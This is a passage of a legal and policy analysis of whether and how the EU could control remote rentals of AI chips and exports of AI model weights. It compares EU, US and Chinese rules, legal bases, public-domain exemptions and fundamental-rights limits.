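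Renting out remote use of AI chips to a foreign customer is probably not an export of the chips under the Dual-Use Regulation. The definition covers goods that leave the EU, and software or technology that a company transmits or makes available abroad, and computing power is none of these. Recital 11 of the Regulation (European Union, 2021) mentions transmissions to a cloud, but it concerns controlled software and technology that a company uploads, not a customer's use of the machine that stores them. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) advises companies to check their controls on remote access, which it treats as a kind of intangible transfer. That advice makes sense where remote access lets a foreign user see controlled designs, but renting out a processor does not necessarily do so.

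A government that wanted to control cloud rentals of AI chips could try to use the rules on technical assistance, which the Regulation defines to include "any other technical service". But the definition's other examples, such as repair, testing and training, all involve help with an item, whereas a cloud company provides the use of one. Even if a court accepted that rentals are technical assistance, Article 8 would cover only customers with a suspected link to weapons or an embargoed military, not Chinese AI companies in general.

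There appears to be no EU guidance on whether renting out a listed chip counts as exporting it. The Commission's 2025 proposal to ban high-performance computing services for Russia suggests that it did not think the existing rules covered such services. Annex I items were already banned for Russia, so a separate ban would have added little if renting counted as exporting.

### American rules and pressure on allies

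The United States has now extended its chip controls to remote computing. Before November 2026, sellers already needed an American licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), they also needed one to sell to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or certain other countries, wherever the buyer was. A seller therefore needs an American licence to sell an H100 in France to the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company, while EU law requires none.

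On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day the EU published its own 2026 list. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese and certain other foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings.

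If a French cloud company buys 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the seller needs an American licence because the rented chips total 15.8 million TPP. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a data centre that later begins to provide such access with chips it already has must get authorisation itself. Sellers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

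BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it thinks are more likely than most countries to let chips pass to other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities. The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but which BIS had never enforced.

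BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These measures target evasion, so a member state would not face them just because the EU limit is 6,000 and the American one was set at 4,800. But a government whose data centres rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies could find it hard to deny tolerating evasion.

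The EU has been moving towards the American position. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (Mondaq) that the 2025 update brought the EU closer to the United States, which had already adopted many of the same controls. The copied example in the TPP notes and the figures chosen in 2026 are further signs of this shift, but they do not prove that Washington asked for them. European officials may have preferred limits that chipmakers already knew, since different limits would have made compliance more expensive.

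### One decision through four routes

Suppose the EU wanted to go further and control the H20. It might require a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600, whatever its density, but only for exports to China. The governments and institutions could try to do this in four ways:

| | Delegated act | National list | Sanctions | New legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The Commission, after all 27 governments notify a commitment | The national government | The High Representative, then jointly with the Commission for the regulation | The Commission |
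| Vote | No vote to adopt, but each government can withhold its commitment | None at EU level | Unanimity for the decision, qualified majority for the regulation | Majority in Parliament and qualified majority in the Council |
| Likely time | 6 to 7 months after the governments notify | Days to a few months | Weeks to a few months once governments agree in principle | Several months at best, possibly years |
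| European Parliament | Can block it, but not amend it | No role | Informed, no vote | Must agree, and can amend it |
| Court review | EU courts, directly or through a national court | National courts, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice | Full for the regulation, limited for the decision | EU courts, directly or through a national court |
| Can it apply to one country only? | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the legal basis is open to challenge |

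The governments have used the delegated act twice for chips, but it is poorly suited to this decision. An Annex I entry applies to every destination outside the EU, and the Commission can add or remove individual countries only in the general licences, as it did with Russia in 2022. It would therefore probably have to lower the limit for the whole world and leave national authorities to approve sales to harmless buyers. EU001 would reduce the effect on trade with the United States and Japan, but a company selling to India would need a licence because of a concern about China. The legal doubts about the 500 series would also apply, and they would be harder to answer if the governments had agreed on the limit among themselves.

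A national list is the fastest route and can target China directly. Lester reports that the published national lists apply to all destinations unless an entry provides otherwise, and Germany already has controls that apply only to Iran. But national lists work less well for chips than for Dutch lithography machines, because any company in the EU can import an H20-class chip and resell it. A German control would not affect a reseller in Austria unless Austria acted too. If all 27 governments adopted the same entry, they would have something close to a common control, but each could later change or drop its own entry.

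Sanctions would suit the purpose best because the Council can choose the country, set the TPP limit itself and replace case-by-case licensing with a ban. The Council of the European Union (2025) tightened its ban on dual-use exports to Belarus in February 2025, but Belarus was already under sanctions for its part in the war against Ukraine. Trade sanctions against China would be a much bigger step, and a single member state with large Chinese investments or exports to China could block them.

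New legislation under the trade article would avoid the veto but would probably not be quick. The last rewrite of the Dual-Use Regulation took nearly five years. According to the dates in European Sources Online, seven months of that came after Parliament and the Council reached a deal. A short law on one subject can pass faster. The ban on Russian gas took about seven months from proposal to adoption.

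If the Court accepts Slovakia's argument against the gas ban, that measures against a single country for foreign-policy reasons belong under Article 215, a law aimed at Chinese buyers of AI chips could fail on the same ground. The Commission would have a better chance with a law that applied to every country meeting certain conditions, as the Anti-Coercion Instrument does, but that would no longer be a decision about one country.

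Legislation does have an advantage if governments want to control remote computing as the United States does. The Commission can only change the list of items in Annex I, and national lists under Article 9 also cover only items, so neither can easily reach a cloud company that rents out chips in France. Parliament and the Council could extend the Regulation to computing services, as they did to technical assistance in 2021. Trade policy has covered services since the Lisbon Treaty, so a rule for all non-EU customers could rest on the trade article. Sanctions could also cover such services, but only for countries or companies that all the governments agreed to target.

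## Could the EU control exports of AI model weights, and who would decide?

The EU controls exports of powerful AI chips but not of the models that companies train on them. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them has a working copy of the model. The National Law Review's account of the 2026 update to Annex I mentions no entry for weights, and no national list appears to have one either. Lester describes the lists that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland have published for other states to use, and the closest item in them is Finland's control on AI chips and related technology. Germany's list, which the European Commission published in May 2026, has seven software entries, none of which names AI models.

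A French company can therefore normally send its weights to a customer in Brazil without a licence. It needs one only if the model fits a control-list entry that officials wrote for something else, or if the licensing authority requires one because of the customer.

### Are weights software or technology?

Annex I defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. A weights file contains numbers that separate code uses in its calculations, but no instructions, so on a strict reading it is data rather than software.

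A model's weights determine most of what it can do, and the same short piece of code can run many different models. A developer can also compile the code and weights into a single executable program. A court would probably treat the code and weights as software when a company delivers them together, but its decision on weights sent alone is harder to predict.

Weights could also count as technology, which Annex I defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods. Most technology entries cover only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the performance that makes the item sensitive.

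Whether weights count as software or technology matters even for powers that do not depend on Annex I, because an electronic transmission is an export only if it contains one or the other. If weights were neither, a government could stop a company from shipping them abroad on a disk but not from emailing them. A court could avoid this odd result by giving "software" its ordinary meaning, which is wider than the Annex I definition, since the definitions in Annex I formally apply only to terms in that annex.

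Most general models would fall outside the list on any of these readings. A model that writes code and answers chemistry questions may help an engineer design a listed machine, as a textbook may, but software entries usually cover only software specially designed or modified for a listed purpose. A general model does not meet that test however capable it is, so the list leaves out the models that worry governments most.

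A model built for a sensitive task may already need a licence. An entry on Germany's control list covers software that extracts the layout of a chip from electron microscope images, aligns the layers and reconstructs the circuit. A neural network trained to do this would probably be covered, along with its code, although the entry does not mention AI. Latvia's list includes software developed for intelligence services and specially designed to extract or destroy information covertly, which could cover a model built for hacking.

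Weights can also contain controlled information. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on confidential designs for the gas turbine compressors whose technology Annex I has covered since November 2026. If a user could extract the designs from the model, exporting the weights would also export the designs. The authority would have to show that the designs could be extracted, which could take a lot of testing.

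Supplying weights with a controlled chip does not change whether the weights need a licence. Exporting a server with an H100 to an Indian university requires a licence, but exporting a general model on its hard disk does not, because the chip's total processing performance is the same whichever model it runs. If the model were itself on the list, the licence for the server would not cover it, because Annex I lets an exporter add only the minimum software needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a licensed item, and a server works without an AI model.

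### Published weights and basic research

Annex I does not control software or technology "in the public domain", which means made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. Weights that a developer posts online under a permissive licence clearly qualify for this exemption. Conditions such as a ban on commercial use may be no more than copyright terms, but a condition that forbids users to pass the file on would probably take the weights out of the exemption.

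It is less clear whether the exemption covers the first upload, because the weights are not public until the developer publishes them. The Netherlands faced a similar question in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a study of how bird flu could spread between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. In 2013 a Dutch court rejected his employer's argument that the exemptions for public information and basic research covered the paper. An appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the question largely unresolved.

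If a court took the same view of weights, a developer would need a licence to publish a listed model, though anyone could export it freely afterwards. A licensing office could hardly assess the end-users, since they could include anyone with an internet connection. In practice, the office would have to either allow the release or ban it.

The research exemption covers only work done mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily directed towards a practical aim. A university that trains a model to study how neural networks learn might qualify, but one that trains a model to find new drugs probably would not. The general notes to Annex I, as the European Commission published them in 2025, grant this exemption only for technology. The note on software does not mention research, so a university could not rely on the exemption if its weights counted as software.

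### What the United States and China have tried

The closest precedent for an EU control is the entry for model weights that BIS, the US export control agency, added to its control list in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS classed the weights as technology, which avoided the argument over whether they are software.

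BIS exempted all published weights, along with closed models less powerful than the best published one. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a hospital in India, but not to publish them online. Companies based in 18 partner countries could have received controlled weights without an individual licence if they met certain conditions. Only ten EU member states were among the 18, so a German company would have had easier access than a Polish one.

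Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500. The weights control never operated, so it is useful as a drafting model but does not show whether such a control works.

The US government took a different approach in June 2026, when it told the American AI developer Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on its national security export controls.

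Customers used these models over the internet and never received the weights. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Similar reasoning could apply to a hosted model, which sends back answers. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, after working with Anthropic on the models' "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). The withdrawal also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

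The United States now has no general export control on AI model weights. It relies on controls over chips and who can rent them, and the June order suggests it may still act against a particular model at short notice.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft could restrict releases by the Chinese companies that supply many of the world's open models. The three measures differ in what they cover:

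| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Thresholds include 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters and a top-ten place on leaderboards |
| Published weights | Exempt | None involved | Possibly covered |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Covered | Some services exempt |
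| Status in December 2026 | Never enforced, formally rescinded | Withdrawn | Consultation closed on 15 November |

### When does an upload become an export?

A milling machine is exported once, when it leaves the EU. It is harder to identify when AI model weights are exported, because the company keeps its own copy and no customs officer sees the other copy leave.

Making a file available abroad counts as an export. A Paris company that gives a customer in Mumbai the password to weights on a French server has therefore probably exported them before the customer downloads anything. If the company posts the weights on a public website, it makes them available in every country at once, including Russia.

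Governments' disagreement over cloud storage also affects model weights, for example when a company copies them to a server in Virginia for its own use. Encryption helps only with storage, since a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

The EU has no general equivalent of the American rule on deemed exports. A Chinese engineer who lives in Paris can work with the weights there without a licence. If she opens the same files from Shanghai on a business trip, her employer may have exported them. The rules on technical assistance cover help given in the EU to visitors from abroad, but only if it is linked to weapons or an embargoed military.

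China's draft addresses part of the problem by focusing on transactions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register a deal if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign company or puts it under foreign control. A test based on transactions is easier to apply than one based on where a file is, but it doesn't suit free releases well, because the developer may never deal directly with the people who download the weights.

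The definition does not cover theft. If hackers copy the weights, the company has not decided to transmit them, and an export licence requirement would not stop the hackers.

### Who could impose a control?

A national licensing authority could already act through the catch-all control. If it suspects that a foreign buyer wants a model for a missile programme, it can tell the developer that the transfer needs a licence. It has to find out in time, because a file can reach the buyer in hours without passing through a port where it could be held. The threat of refusing future licences is also weak, since the buyer won't need spare parts for the weights.

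The catch-all control is poorly suited to public releases, because the authority would have no particular buyer to suspect. A weapons programme could download the model, as it could almost any useful file. Some control is possible after publication if a foreign military pays the developer to adapt the model. Seven states (Belgium only in part) have extended the licence requirement for technical assistance to unlisted items when the authority has warned the provider of a weapons-related use. France and Germany have not, according to the European Commission.

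A government could control whole classes of model by adding weights to its national list on grounds of public security, which could take only weeks. Companies could avoid such a control more easily than the Dutch controls on lithography machines. If France listed weights, a developer could send them to its Irish subsidiary, which could then export them. Article 11 would allow France to require a licence for the transfer to Ireland, but France has not adopted that option.

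A company could also train the model on rented servers in Norway, so the weights would not be exported from the EU. If it then sold them from its Paris office to a buyer in India, it might count as a broker. However, 15 member states have extended brokering controls to weapons-related deals in unlisted items, but France and Germany have not.

An Annex I entry would prevent companies from choosing the member state with the laxest rules. All 27 governments could commit to controlling weights, but the legal doubts about the 500 series would be greater for weights, because there is no public sign that Wassenaar Arrangement members ever came close to agreeing on them. The United States has also abandoned its own rule, so a commitment among EU governments alone would subject European developers to a control that their American competitors do not face.

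A developer that objected to a weights entry could also avoid it by publishing its model in the weeks between the adoption of the new list and its entry into force, and the public-domain exemption would then cover the model permanently. The Commission could try to prevent this through the general notes, which are part of Annex I and already exclude some encryption software from the exemption for mass-market products. But ending the exemption for published models would be a political choice about free speech and research, which is hard to describe as a non-essential detail.

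Only new legislation could settle when uploading model weights becomes an export, whether staff access counts as one, and whether the rules should cover use of a model over the internet. Legislation is the slowest route, but the only one in which the legislature would openly decide whether to restrict publication.

### Is publishing a model trade?

A licence requirement for selling weights abroad would pass the Court's trade test, because it governs whether a sale to a foreign customer can go ahead. A free release is a harder case. In 2017 the Court held that the Marrakesh Treaty, which lets organisations exchange books across borders in formats that blind people can read, was outside trade policy, partly because non-profit bodies exchange the copies for non-commercial purposes.

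Someone who publishes weights for free could make the same argument. But companies often give models away to attract paying customers, and the Dual-Use Regulation already covers free transfers of listed software and technology. The Court would probably accept trade policy as the legal basis for controlling weights sent to foreign recipients, whether or not they pay.

An effective rule on public releases of model weights, however, would have to restrict publication inside the EU too. A website could block foreign visitors, but anyone in the EU could download the file and pass it on. That part of the rule would go beyond trade with non-EU countries, so its natural legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows laws to harmonise the internal market. The EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general models to protect them against cyberattacks, already relies mainly on this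 article.

Parliament and the Council could combine the trade and internal-market articles, because both use the ordinary legislative procedure. They would have to show that the law improved the internal market, for example by preventing the 27 member states from adopting different rules on publishing models. If the main aim was to stop one rival country from obtaining European models, Slovakia's argument in the gas case would also apply.

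### Would the control survive a challenge based on rights?

Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". It is uncertain whether weights count as information under this article. People don't read a weights file to learn what the developer thinks, but researchers study weights and share them to communicate results.

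American law is unsettled on a similar point. In 1999 a US appeals court held that licensing the publication of encryption source code violated free speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never gave a final ruling. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections anyway. That advice would also suit the EU, because a licensing system that ignored Article 11 could fail years later if the Court decided that weights were information.

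The Charter also protects scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business. The business argument is the weakest, because the Court has long allowed broad regulation of business in the public interest. Research has stronger protection. In a 2020 case about a Hungarian law on foreign universities, the Court held that academic freedom includes the freedom to disseminate information.

Any of these rights can be restricted if the restriction has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate. Requiring a licence to send a very capable closed model to a foreign company would probably meet these conditions, since the developer does not intend to publish the model and the authority can examine the buyer. Requiring a licence before publication is much harder to justify. European human rights law allows prior restraints on publication but requires judges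 to examine them with great care. Licensing offices have no deadline, so one could block a release indefinitely without ever refusing a licence.

The control would also have to be effective. If foreign buyers can download an equally capable Chinese model, blocking exports of a European one protects nobody. For this reason, the American rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. An EU control would be easier to defend with a similar exemption, or if China adopted its draft and the supply of strong open models shrank.

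### Who wants such controls in Europe?

No EU institution or member state appears to have formally proposed controlling exports of AI model weights. The Commission has worried that AI technology could leave the EU through companies' investments abroad, and in January 2025 it asked governments to review such investments in AI, chips and quantum technology. That recommendation does not restrict the transfer of models.

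European governments have tended to resist rules on AI models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act negotiations, and the final law exempts developers of open models from some duties. Mistral AI, a French company and one of Europe's leading model developers, publishes the weights of many of its models. France would therefore have a strong commercial reason to withhold its commitment to an Annex I entry, and one refusal would be enough to block the entry.

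The best argument for controlling exports of model weights is that the present rules are inconsistent. A company needs a licence to send one H100 to India, but not to send a model that took thousands of them to train. Supporters of the present rules could reply that a foreign military also needs chips to run the model, and that governments can track chips more easily than files. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models if governments apply them at the right points.

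An EU control might matter most for foreign models. American developers have traditionally run their strongest models on their own servers and kept the weights private, as Vagle notes, but some of those servers may be in Europe. If a copy of an American model is stored in a data centre in Ireland, sending it to Singapore is an export from the EU, and an EU licence requirement could apply.
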